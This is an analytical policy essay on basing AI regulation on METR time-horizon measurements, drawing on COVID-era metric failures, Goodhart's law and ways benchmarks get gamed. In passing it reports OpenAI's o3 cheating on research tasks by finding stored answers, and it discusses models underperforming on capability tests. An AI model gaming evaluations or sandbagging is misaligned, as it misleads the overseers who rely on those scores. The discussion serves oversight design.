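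In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Overall progress depends on training compute as well as better algorithms, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find.

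If Cotra is right, researchers' speed could serve as an early warning, since it would rise several-fold before overall progress doubled. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Benchmark scores are more reliable, but they arrive later.

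### Disputing a forecast

People can dispute a forecast more easily than a measurement. Anthropic forecast that it would meet its threshold, but it has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. A company that wanted to avoid new duties could forecast the opposite and redact its reasons. If the threshold were set in law, the regulator might then have to prove in court what a model that doesn't exist yet will be able to do.

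A bad forecast can also discredit a sound decision. When Johnson announced England's second lockdown on 31 October 2020, his advisers showed an outdated projection of up to 4,000 deaths a day. The modellers had already produced lower figures. Opponents of the lockdown attacked the projection, although the rising number of hospital patients was a strong reason for the lockdown without it.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI recently. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A rule based on that forecast would have triggered action too late.

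The reply to this objection is that any trigger with a lead time already relies on a forecast. A drafter who sets a trigger at a time horizon of 12.6 hours to prevent harm at 40 hours is predicting that the horizon will double every 3.6 months for the next six months. That prediction is no more certain when the law states only the measured number, though it is harder to notice.

Legislators can make the forecast harder to manipulate by fixing the method in advance. For example, a rule could multiply the latest reading by 2^(L/D), where L is the lead time and D is the doubling time, and trigger the policy if the result is above 40 hours. The rule would also name the set of results used to calculate D. At a six-month lead time, a reading of 15 hours gives a forecast of about 48 hours if D is 3.6 months and 27 hours if D is seven months. The parties could still argue about D, but they would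 have to use published data.

A rule could also take effect when either a forecast or a measurement crosses the threshold, as in Anthropic's policy. A company's forecast could then make its duties start earlier, but a low forecast could not cancel them once a model had measured above the threshold. An outside evaluator would still need to see the company's internal results, because measurements that start only at release can come months after the research the rule was supposed to govern.

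## Preventing the number from being gamed

Suppose a city closes any school where fewer than 60% of pupils pass a maths test. One head teacher alters the marks. Another lets only the strongest pupils sit the test. A third obtains the questions and has everyone memorise the answers. A fourth moves lessons from geometry, which the test leaves out, to algebra, which it covers. All four schools stay open, and critics would probably accuse them all of gaming the test.

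The city needs a different remedy for each way of raising scores. It can punish the head teacher who altered marks, because that is fraud. It can define which pupils must sit the test, so that schools can't choose who takes it, and it can write new questions every year so that memorised answers are useless. The school that taught more algebra broke no rule, and its pupils really are better at algebra. If the city thinks geometry matters too, it has to change the test.

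People who report COVID-19 cases and people who build AI models can change the measured number in the same ways. They can falsify the data, change what gets counted, raise a score without raising the ability it is meant to measure, or make a real improvement that happens to suit the test.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms of Goodhart's law explain why a measure stops tracking a goal, regardless of who is responsible. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four.

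Regressional Goodhart comes from the ordinary gap between a proxy and a goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will usually play better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. A statistician can correct for this by treating the measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If G and ξ are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, someone who scores 10 points above average on M is probably about 5 points above average on G.

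In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a proxy and the goal changes at extreme values. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a program that learns to rate an AI model's answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the program may learn to give long answers higher scores. A model trained to raise its score then writes longer answers that are no better.

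Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a person or an AI system manipulates the proxy. The models in that 2022 paper were too weak to do this. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of research engineering tasks, for example by finding the answer that the scoring program had stored. On METR's main set of tasks, o3 cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts.

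Falsifying data and changing what counts are both adversarial. Memorising answers can be adversarial or accidental, because an AI model's training data may unintentionally include test questions. Teaching to the test is closest to causal Goodhart. For example, algebra scores used to correlate with general mathematical ability, but extra algebra lessons raise the scores without improving geometry.

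A bad proxy does more harm when very large gaps between it and the goal are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the harm is small when the gaps follow a bell curve. But if huge gaps are more common than huge values of the goal, the highest scores can correspond to lower values of the goal. Suppose most AI models have true time horizons of between one and ten hours, but a few one-hour models have memorised the answers and score 100 hours. A score of eight hours is then good evidence of ability, but a model that scores 100 hours has probably memorised the answers.

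### The Sicilian data case

At the end of March 2021, Italian police put three people in Sicily under house arrest, including a senior official in the regional health department. Prosecutors in Trapani alleged that officials had sent false COVID-19 data to ISS, the national health institute, in about 40 incidents since November, to keep the island from becoming a red zone. The officials allegedly did this by spreading deaths and cases over several days. SiracusaOggi's *Inchiesta sui dati covid in Sicilia, nelle intercettazioni spunta anche Siracusa* reports that some telephone calls recorded by investigators mentioned data "to spread".

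Italy's zone system gave regions both a motive and an opportunity to game the number. Blitz Quotidiano wrote that regional politicians publicly called for one zone colour or another and then sent in the data themselves.

The region's health chief, Ruggero Razza, was also under investigation. He resigned, saying he wanted to spare the regional government controversy. He denied that Sicily had hidden infections and said it had often acted earlier and more strictly than the national government.

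Prosecutors in Palermo, who later handled the case, doubted part of the alleged motive. According to BlogSicilia's *La dirigente indagata torna al suo posto e anche col massimo dell'indennità* (2022), they considered the number of deaths irrelevant to a region's colour. The arrested official told them that her department had suggested classing Sicily as at risk because the trend was worrying, even though the figures did not yet require it. Razza returned to office in June 2021. By April 2022 a court had lifted the official's suspension and she was running another regional department while still under investigation. By then the case had produced no finding that anyone falsified data, so it would be wrong to cite it as proven fraud.

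The allegation about cases matters more for a trigger than the one about deaths, since case data did affect a region's colour. But spreading cases out only postpones them, and in a growing epidemic the backlog soon becomes hard to hide. Suppose weekly cases go from 1,000 to 1,400, 1,960 and 2,744, and a region wants to report growth of 20% a week instead of 40%. It has to hold back 200 cases in the second week, and its backlog grows to 720 in the third and 1,736 in the fourth, more than the 1,728 cases it reports that week. Avoiding a red classification for a single week is much easier.

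The best-documented Italian case of bad data changing a region's colour is still Lombardy's, and nobody has shown that Lombardy's blank fields were deliberate.

### Britain's 100,000 tests a day

The British government met a COVID-19 testing target by counting test kits as soon as it sent them out. On 2 April 2020, when the country was carrying out about 10,000 tests a day, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised 100,000 a day by the end of the month. On 1 May he announced a total of 122,347 for 30 April. This included about 40,000 kits that the government had posted to people's homes or sent to other sites, whether or not anyone used them. Without them, the total was about 82,000.

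Two days after the deadline, the daily total had fallen to about 76,000, even counting the posted kits. In August the government removed about 1.3 million tests from its running total because it had counted kits once when it sent them out and again when laboratories processed them.

David Norgrove chaired the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics. In June he wrote to Hancock that the aim seemed to be to show "the largest possible number of tests, even at the expense of understanding". He argued that testing figures should help people understand the epidemic and show how well the government was running the programme. The published total did neither well because it combined completed tests with kits that had only been posted.

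Hancock's target did have an effect. Even excluding the posted kits, testing increased about eightfold in four weeks, and it is unlikely to have grown as quickly if he had promised only to do more. If he had defined a test as a sample that a laboratory had processed, he would have kept the pressure on officials and removed the easiest way to meet the target without processing more samples, though he would probably have missed the target.

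### Looking for numbers that stop just short

Statisticians can look for manipulation from the reported numbers alone by checking whether unusually many fall just on the favourable side of a threshold, which economists call bunching. Germany had a rule for districts above 50 weekly cases per 100,000 people. Suppose 40 districts reported between 45 and 55. Without manipulation, about 20 should be below 50, and 30 or more would be below it by chance only about once in 900 times.

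Bunching can also be a sign that a rule works. If district officials tighten restrictions at 45 because they want to stay below 50, and infections then level off, districts will bunch just below 50 without anyone manipulating the count. Hospital admissions a week or two later can help to distinguish this from gaming, since they level off only if infections really did.

Bunching just past a threshold is easiest to interpret when nobody can control the result precisely. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie et al., 2019) examines New York's high school exit exams, which teachers used to mark at their own schools. It estimates that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass mark. The bunching disappeared after the state stopped schools from re-marking papers that had just failed and barred teachers from marking their own pupils' work.

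Researchers have also checked COVID-19 data for more general signs of invention. *Benford's Law and COVID-19 Reporting* (Koch and Okamura, 2020) examined how often each digit came first in reported case numbers. In naturally growing quantities, about 30% of figures begin with a 1, and people who make up numbers often fail to reproduce this pattern. China's figures fitted it about as well as those of Italy and the United States, so the study found no evidence of manipulation.

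In *Underdispersion*, Kobak (2022) found counts that were too smooth in several countries, including Russia. If a region averages 100 cases a day, chance alone should usually move the count by about 10 in either direction. The probability of the count staying between 97 and 103 every day for two weeks is less than one in ten million. Real outbreaks vary even more than this calculation assumes, because one person can infect many others.

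Neither study tested whether reported figures clustered just below a policy threshold. They suggest that some governments published implausible figures, but they give no reason to assume that officials everywhere underreported cases to avoid restrictions.

### How easily a company could influence a time horizon

A model's time horizon can depend on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, which a forum writer called shash42 posted in December 2025, counted only 14 tasks in METR's data that were between one and four hours long. These tasks mattered most that year because the best models had horizons in that range. METR kept most of the questions and answers private, but short descriptions of the tasks were public, and most of the 14 involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning. A company that wanted a longer horizon could pay for similar problems and train its model on them.

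The post does not accuse any company of doing this. It argues that companies have commercial reasons to train on these subjects anyway, so METR measures AI models where their developers are trying hardest. That training corresponds to the extra algebra in the school example.

A company's training choices can also lower its model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that take two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic avoided training on such problems for safety reasons.

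Small changes in the raw scores also produce large changes in the time horizon. According to a commenter on the post, GPT-5 scored 70% across METR's tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, but Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice as long. A company that gained five percentage points by training on the right topics could therefore appear to have doubled its model's ability.

In the comments, a METR employee, speaking personally, answered the post's claim that METR's choice of curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. The trend survived when this employee used a different curve, and shash42 largely accepted the point. This was a good answer to the statistical objection. The objection that matters for gaming is the limited number and range of tasks, and METR's staff mostly agreed with it. One of the original paper's authors put it near the top of the reasons why people overrate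 the measure.

In March 2026 METR checked whether models did suspiciously well on tasks whose solutions were public. Its suite of 228 tasks included 34 of these, each with a request not to train on it. If a developer had ignored the request, its model's horizon should fall when those tasks are left out. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, and some rose.

Nearly all of that fall came from four research engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of its attempts at them, up from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Training on the answers could have caused a jump like that. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Outsiders can't easily verify this, but Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other problems of the same kind, which supports Anthropic's statement.

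The comparison is much less useful for detecting whether a model was trained on similar problems, because such training would improve its results on both public and private tasks.

### When a low score becomes valuable

Developers now benefit from reporting a long time horizon because it impresses customers and investors. A legal threshold could reverse that incentive for any model close to it. If a time horizon above 20 hours triggered months of extra testing, a developer might prefer a measurement of 19 hours.

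Developers can already keep a model's training compute below a legal threshold. Models may also underperform in tests of their abilities.

A high score is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a low score. A model that completes an unfamiliar 20-hour task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, whereas a model that fails might still succeed under other conditions. A legislature could therefore let a high result from any competent tester trigger the policy, but require more evidence before a low result exempts a model.

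METR doesn't count a success if the model cheated, which guards against inflated scores. But a developer hoping to stay below a threshold would have a reason to argue that its own model had cheated. The rule should define cheating before anyone knows which side the definition will favour.

### What the defences cost

| Defence | Against inflated scores | Against deflated scores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
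| Private tasks | Strong against memorised answers | Little help | Writing and timing new tasks |
| Independent testers | Strong | Some help | Skilled staff and early access to models |
| Checks for cheating | Strong if reviewers are thorough | Some help | Reading long records of each attempt |
| Random audits | Strong | Some help | Repeating the measurement |
| Penalties for false reports | Only if someone lied | Only if someone lied | Investigations and court cases |

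Private tasks take a lot of work to prepare because people have to do them first. For the set that supplies most of METR's tasks, skilled people made 563 timed attempts, which took more than 1,500 hours. Longer tasks would take even more time. If three people each did 50 tasks of 20 hours, that would take 3,000 hours, not counting the time spent writing the tasks. Developers will also learn what the tasks involve if testers run them on the developers' own computers without an agreement about what happens to the records.

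Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for faults. shash42 could criticise the suite because METR had published so much about it. METR also has to trust the people who write its tasks. One of them, in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, objected to how easily METR gave that trust, while denying any misconduct. A reasonable compromise would be to keep tasks private while they are in use and publish them once they are retired.

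Independent testers matter partly because even an honest measurement involves many choices. METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for timing people could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish the tasks faster than the professionals METR hires, so using their times would shorten every horizon. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would lengthen the horizons. A company that measured its own model could choose the convention that suited it and still report the result truthfully.

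The New York exams show how much independent marking can achieve, but testing an AI model takes more work than marking an exam. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks and was possible only because Anthropic gave the testers access. Testers who need the company's permission to return next year have a reason to soften their criticism, so a law that relies on independent testing should give testers a right of access.

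A regulator could pick one model in five at random, repeat the measurement and compare the result with the developer's. The closest pandemic equivalent was the infection survey run by Britain's Office for National Statistics, which tested randomly chosen households. A local official could not lower its results by delaying reports or discouraging people from getting tested. Independent measurement can require a large operation. In the autumn of 2020 the survey was expanding towards 150,000 people in England every fortnight.

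Audits deter false reports only if the penalties are large enough. If q is the chance that the regulator catches a false report, F is the fine and B is what the developer gains by lying, honesty pays when:

q × F > B

Suppose a regulator audits one model in five and detects half of the false reports it examines, so that a false report has a 10% chance of being caught. If lying saves a developer $50 million, the fine has to exceed $500 million for lying to lose money on average. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which at the same odds outweighs a gain of only $100,000. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, including for supplying misleading information. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, enough to outweigh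 a gain of $60 million.

Loss of reputation and the risk that an employee will report the lie add to these figures. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers, which may raise the chance of detection more cheaply than extra audits would.

Very large fines could also punish honest mistakes. If a developer risked $600 million for an error like Lombardy's blank fields or METR's faulty curve, its lawyers would tell it to measure as little as possible. SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A rule for time horizons should include the same exemption and require developers to correct errors promptly once they find them.

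## Writing a rule that does not rest on the number alone

In some hotels, smoke in a bedroom makes the fire doors close automatically and sets off an alarm at reception, but a member of staff goes to look before anyone evacuates the building. Staff check first because evacuating 300 guests by mistake at night does a good deal of harm, while closing a door by mistake does none. A legislature can likewise have some measures take effect automatically when a model reaches a given time horizon and leave others to officials.

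### Four ways to use a reading

The designs below run from the one that leaves most to the number to the one that leaves least.

| Design | What happens when a value crosses the threshold | Consequences it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | The developer has the duty at once | Notifying the regulator, outside testing, a short wait |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer has the duty unless it proves that the model does not need it | Stronger security, limits on who can use the model |
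| Duty to investigate | Officials must examine the model and decide by a deadline | Blocking a release |
| One input to a judgment | Officials weigh the value with other evidence | A long halt to training, withdrawing a widely used model |

A presumption and a duty to investigate differ mainly in who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model scores 9 hours against a threshold of 8, and nobody can show whether it is dangerous. The developer has to accept extra obligations under a presumption, like the EU's for models above 10²⁵ operations, but has none under a duty to investigate until officials find a danger.

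Whether to make a halt automatic is the hardest choice. A halt does the most harm if it is a mistake, which is a reason to leave the decision to officials, but their investigation may take too long to prevent the harm. A law can combine the two designs by imposing an automatic hold of a few weeks, during which officials decide whether to extend it.

The kind of ability also matters. In its 2025 advice to the US government, METR asked for standards for measuring two kinds: abilities that threaten the public directly, such as skill at cyberattacks, and abilities that amplify other risks, such as working independently on long tasks. A time horizon measures only the second kind, so a regulator can use it to decide which models to examine closely, but not which safeguards they need.

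### Amodei's plan of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a US law for the most advanced models that mixes several of these designs. He names five elements, which are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing frontier development more generally.

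Some of the duties quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) would be automatic. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, they could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models, and a government agency could extend that period considerably. Blocking a model would instead depend on the government's judgment, since it could stop a release, or even training, only if the risk to the public was unacceptable and after a defined administrative process.

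Somebody would have to define "significantly greater", and a time horizon would suit this purpose better than most measures. Testers can give the old and new models the same tasks, which cancels out many measurement errors. A law could start the wait whenever a new model's time horizon was at least 1.5 times the old one's. It should compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait. Otherwise, a company could release three models, each with a time horizon 1.4 times the previous one's, and nearly triple its models' time horizon without waiting.

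David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argued that large developers can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell one family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If audits and evaluators cost $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, and one with $50 million would spend 20%.

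Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who helps companies write safety policies, has encountered a version of this problem. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes developers that reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might take the whole team away from research.

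Sacks's objection is a good reason to exempt small custom models, and a law limited to frontier models would exempt most of them. It is a weaker reason to have no law, since a threshold can separate a company that trains a leading model from one that adapts it to process invoices. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

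Another suspicion is about who chooses the threshold. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow down. A limit on everyone's progress may benefit whoever is ahead. The November plan partly addresses this by giving powers to the government, but the agency would still need its own experts to avoid relying on the companies' figures.

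### The case for automatic triggers

An automatic trigger lets a developer prepare, because it knows which result will require stronger security and can hire people and buy equipment before its models reach that result. Painter has seen this happen with if-then commitments, in which a company promises a particular protection if its models gain a particular ability. Managers who might otherwise treat security as nice to have but unconnected to the product put more people on it, because poor security could delay the next model.

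If-then commitments also let people agree on a rule while disagreeing about the future. As Painter points out, someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away has little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule will require nothing for decades.

A binding trigger also speeds up the response, and would have removed most of Britain's 45-day wait for a lockdown in autumn 2020. AI companies have stronger reasons to argue for delay than most ministers did, because a few months' lead over a competitor may be worth billions of dollars.

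Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, explains how such pressure could defeat a system that relies on judgment. One popular proposal would require a company to write a safety case, an argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control, and to stop development if outside auditors find the argument unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable of doing serious harm. Auditors would therefore have to rely on impressions that others could dispute, under heavy pressure to let development continue. They might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, and they could officially approve dangerous models.

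Westover also thinks such a system would act too late. A driver heading for a cliff should brake before reaching the edge, even when they know exactly where it is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

Westover's alternatives do not depend on measuring danger. One would forbid companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, and another would limit the computing power they spend on that research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company spend at most 15% of its computing power on research into more capable models, with auditors verifying the split. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

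A company cannot escape limits of this kind by getting a low score on a test. But it must slow down even when its research is harmless, so the proposal makes sense mainly to people who already believe that progress at full speed is unsafe. Westover believes this, citing recent security failures. Someone who is unsure has more reason to prefer a trigger that depends on what models can do.

Automatic rules can also have less effect than expected. Lifland estimates that Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a delay of about four months for superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which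 is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent.

### The case for judgment

Lombardy's shops closed because of an error that an official with the power to wait two or three days could have caught. No drafter can list every such error in advance, and under a rule that allows no exceptions, each one leads to a mistaken decision.

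Even an accurate trigger could be harmful in some situations. Painter describes a developer about to cross its own limit when equally dangerous models are already available from other countries. Stopping would hardly reduce the danger and might increase it, for example by leaving defenders with weaker tools. Early company policies therefore included an escape clause that let the developer continue if it warned the authorities that the overall risk was intolerable and called for government action.

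An escape clause of this kind could leave the rule with little effect, because a company will nearly always be able to point to a competitor. Painter thinks policies need to spell out what a company must do when it uses such a clause. If the rule is a law, a regulator should decide whether the conditions hold, since the company asking for the exception profits from it.

Supporters of fixed limits accept some of this argument. Westover writes that, ideally, a competent organisation would continually decide how much AI research is safe, but doubts that anyone could agree on such a system or write it into law. Lifland thinks officials cannot avoid contested judgments about blocking models because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving the government this power, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their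 own.

Relying on judgment can lead to delay, because an official who is unsure can always ask for another test, and nobody has to take responsibility for a decision that hasn't been made. By early December 2026, VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay without a new law.

A deadline helps only if the law also states what happens when officials miss it. A limit on who can use a new model should stay in place until officials decide, so that delay doesn't favour release. An order to withdraw a model that hospitals or banks rely on should lapse unless officials renew it with reasons. Amodei's waiting period instead has a fixed minimum that takes effect without any decision, and officials use their judgment to decide whether to lengthen it.

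### Why a low reading should clear nobody

A company could ask a regulator to exempt any model below the threshold. Suppose the regulator looks at 50 models, ten of which could help with serious cyberattacks. Twelve of the 50, including six of the dangerous ones, have a time horizon above the 8-hour threshold. Half of those twelve are dangerous, so they are a sensible place to start looking. But if the regulator exempted the other 38, it would miss four of the ten dangerous models.

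Low readings are becoming weaker evidence as well. Painter explains that most arguments that a model is safe have been "inability" arguments. Testers gave the model harder and harder tasks until it failed, and concluded that it probably could not do anything more dangerous. This works only if testers have tasks hard enough for the model to fail. METR spent months building research tasks that would take experts a full day, and early models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. A company that tests a model only on tasks the model can do, or publishes results that no outside expert examines, has not shown where the model's abilities end.

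Painter suggests that future rules may need triggers other than failed tests, such as incident reports or how much a company uses AI in its own research. Arguments for safety would then have to rest on how well the company monitors and controls its models.

Liability law could bring the exemption back if a court treated a reading below the threshold as proof that a company had been careful. Amodei opposes this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as arguing that complying with an AI law should not shield a company from liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a company that suspected its model was dangerous would have a reason to investigate it even at a reading of 7 hours 59 minutes. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both liability and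 federal law.

### The American Community Levels

Combining several indicators seems to allow a fixed rule that doesn't rely on one number. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried this in February 2022.

CDC's previous scale used new cases and the percentage of tests that were positive. If the two indicated different levels, officials were to use the higher one, according to CDC's 2021 *Guidance for Implementing COVID-19 Prevention Strategies*. CDC recommended masks in indoor public spaces in counties with "substantial" or "high" transmission. By February 2022, more than 95% of US counties were at one of those two levels, although vaccines and the milder omicron variant had made each infection less dangerous on average.

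The new scale, called Community Levels, measured the threat to hospitals and the risk of severe illness instead of how widely the virus was spreading. Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023), in *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, give the conditions for a "high" level:

| New cases per 100,000 people in a week | Hospital admissions per 100,000 in a week | | Share of hospital beds with COVID-19 patients |
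|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 20 or more | or | 15% or more |
| 200 or more | 10 or more | or | 10% or more |

The map changed overnight, and about 70% of Americans now lived in places with a low or medium level, where CDC no longer recommended masks for everyone. The virus was no less common than the day before. The map changed because CDC had decided that a different outcome mattered. That decision was defensible, but the new map was easy to mistake for good news about infections.

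#### How well the levels warned

CDC had looked for indicators that tracked deaths and intensive care three weeks later, to leave time for precautions to work. *Evaluation of the United States definitions for COVID-19 community risk levels* (Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which about 70% of high ratings for counties correctly predicted elevated mortality during the delta and omicron waves. That figure is less impressive because rating every county high would have been right about as often in the worst quarter that Bilinski and colleagues examined. Weekly deaths that quarter were above 1 per 100,000 about 74% of the time, weighting counties by population.

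CDC also gave up some warning time. Its slides, *Scientific Rationale summary COVID 19 Community Levels* (2022), show that it rejected test positivity and measures of recent growth. In a later comparison, *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators*, positivity changed direction about four days before hospital admissions did. *Generating simple classification rules to predict local surges in COVID-19 hospitalizations* makes the more basic criticism that CDC had not tied the levels to the event that mattered, a local health system running out of capacity. The paper offers simple rules designed to predict that event four or eight weeks ahead.

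The ratings were unstable too. When Mokhtar and colleagues applied the formula to two years of data, about a quarter of counties changed level from one week to the next. Only 30% of counties at the medium level stayed there for three weeks. Lowering one threshold for occupied beds from 10% to 5% raised that share to 45%, and the researchers expected this change to have little effect on the accuracy of the predictions.

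#### What three indicators added

The formula was hard to follow. A county with 8% of beds occupied and 12 weekly admissions per 100,000 people was at a medium level with 199 weekly cases per 100,000 and a high level with 200. Residents could not check this using only their own county's hospitals, because officials calculated the hospital figures for groups of counties that shared hospitals. According to CDC, hospitals and nursing homes also had to keep using the old transmission scale, so a nurse could live in a "low" county and work under the rules for "high" transmission.

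Combining three indicators may have gained very little. Bilinski and colleagues found that new admissions alone predicted deaths and intensive care use three weeks later as consistently as all three indicators together, provided that they recalculated the thresholds every week from recent data on how many admissions led to deaths. This worked better than any fixed formula they tried, because variants and immunity kept changing the relationship between admissions and deaths. In May 2023, CDC replaced the Community Levels with a scale based on admissions.

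AI regulators cannot copy the weekly recalculation because they have no weekly count of AI catastrophes to compare with test results, but they can still learn from the choice of indicators. Hospital admissions and occupied beds rise together, so the second adds little to the first. Scores on other programming tests likewise add little to time horizons. A test of hacking ability or a record of real incidents is more likely to provide information that the time horizon does not.

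The way a rule combines its indicators affects both how many dangerous models it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. Suppose two independent tests each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones. A rule that acts when either test is positive catches 96% of the dangerous models but flags 36% of the harmless ones. A rule that requires both to be positive catches only 64% of the dangerous models but flags 4% of the harmless ones. A positive result on either test should therefore be enough to start an investigation, while an order to withdraw a model should normally require both.

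### A draft rule, tested on Claude Mythos Preview

A short rule could use each measure for the decision it suits. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. **Examination.** This duty applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or a time horizon above 8 hours. The developer must notify the regulator before training a more capable model and let licensed testers examine that model before release. The time horizon is the one at 50% reliability on a named version of a task suite, and the upper end of its confidence interval decides.
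2. **Safeguards.** The testers must measure how much the model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. If it reaches the published level on either test, the developer must restrict access and protect the model from theft. It may dispute the result, but the safeguards stay in place meanwhile.
3. **Orders.** The regulator has 30 days to rule on a dispute. It may block a release, halt training or withdraw a model only after giving written reasons and a prompt hearing.
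4. **No exemption.** A low or missing reading does not end an investigation or remove a safeguard.

Claude Mythos Preview is a hard test for such a rule. Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability, and METR published a measurement for it in May 2026, along with a notice about values above 16 hours.

| 2026 | Trigger at 8 hours alone | Trigger at 20 hours alone | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
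| February: METR publishes its reading for Claude Opus 4.6 | Fires for Opus 4.6 | Does not fire | Anthropic must let testers examine its next, more capable model |
| April: Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | No published reading yet | No published reading yet | A cyber test can require restrictions before release |
| May: METR publishes its reading for Mythos Preview | Fires | Nobody can say reliably | Safeguards can already be in force |

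An 8-hour trigger would have covered Mythos Preview, but it would already have fired for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released generally. Officials could not have used it to tell that the new model needed different treatment. A 20-hour trigger might have separated the two models if the task suite could have measured that far. Even then, the result would have come a month after Anthropic made its decision.

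The time horizon is more useful than the compute threshold in the draft rule because Opus 4.6's measured time horizon gives testers access to the next model, Mythos. The compute threshold might not have given them access, since outsiders' estimates did not put Mythos above 10²⁶ operations.

A cyber test could have identified the danger itself. Testers could give the model current versions of widely used software, ask it to find and exploit unknown flaws, and have experts confirm each result. Unlike a long time horizon, a high score would also suggest a particular response, which is to let the software's makers fix the flaws before the public can use the model.

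This kind of test produces dangerous exploits, so testers would have to store them securely and report the underlying flaws. Somebody must also choose the level that requires safeguards. That threshold should reflect how much a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine, which companies often ask Painter about. Cyber tests may also saturate, as METR's task suites did.

Anthropic restricted the model without any such law, so the draft rule would have changed little for this release. The rule is useful because it would apply the same requirement to a developer that is less cautious or more desperate for revenue. As drafted, though, a small firm that adapts a downloaded model could count as having "trained" a model with a time horizon above 8 hours. To answer Sacks, the first clause should add that the duty falls on whoever trained the original, unless the firm makes the model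 substantially more capable or removes its safeguards.

### Where the comparison with COVID-19 fails

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compares slowing AI progress to "flattening the curve", the effort in 2020 to spread infections over a longer period so that hospitals could cope. The comparison explains why speed matters even if the total does not change. It is imperfect because AI models keep the abilities they gain, whereas hospital beds free up as patients leave. Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the extra months to repair software, improve security or learn to control the models.

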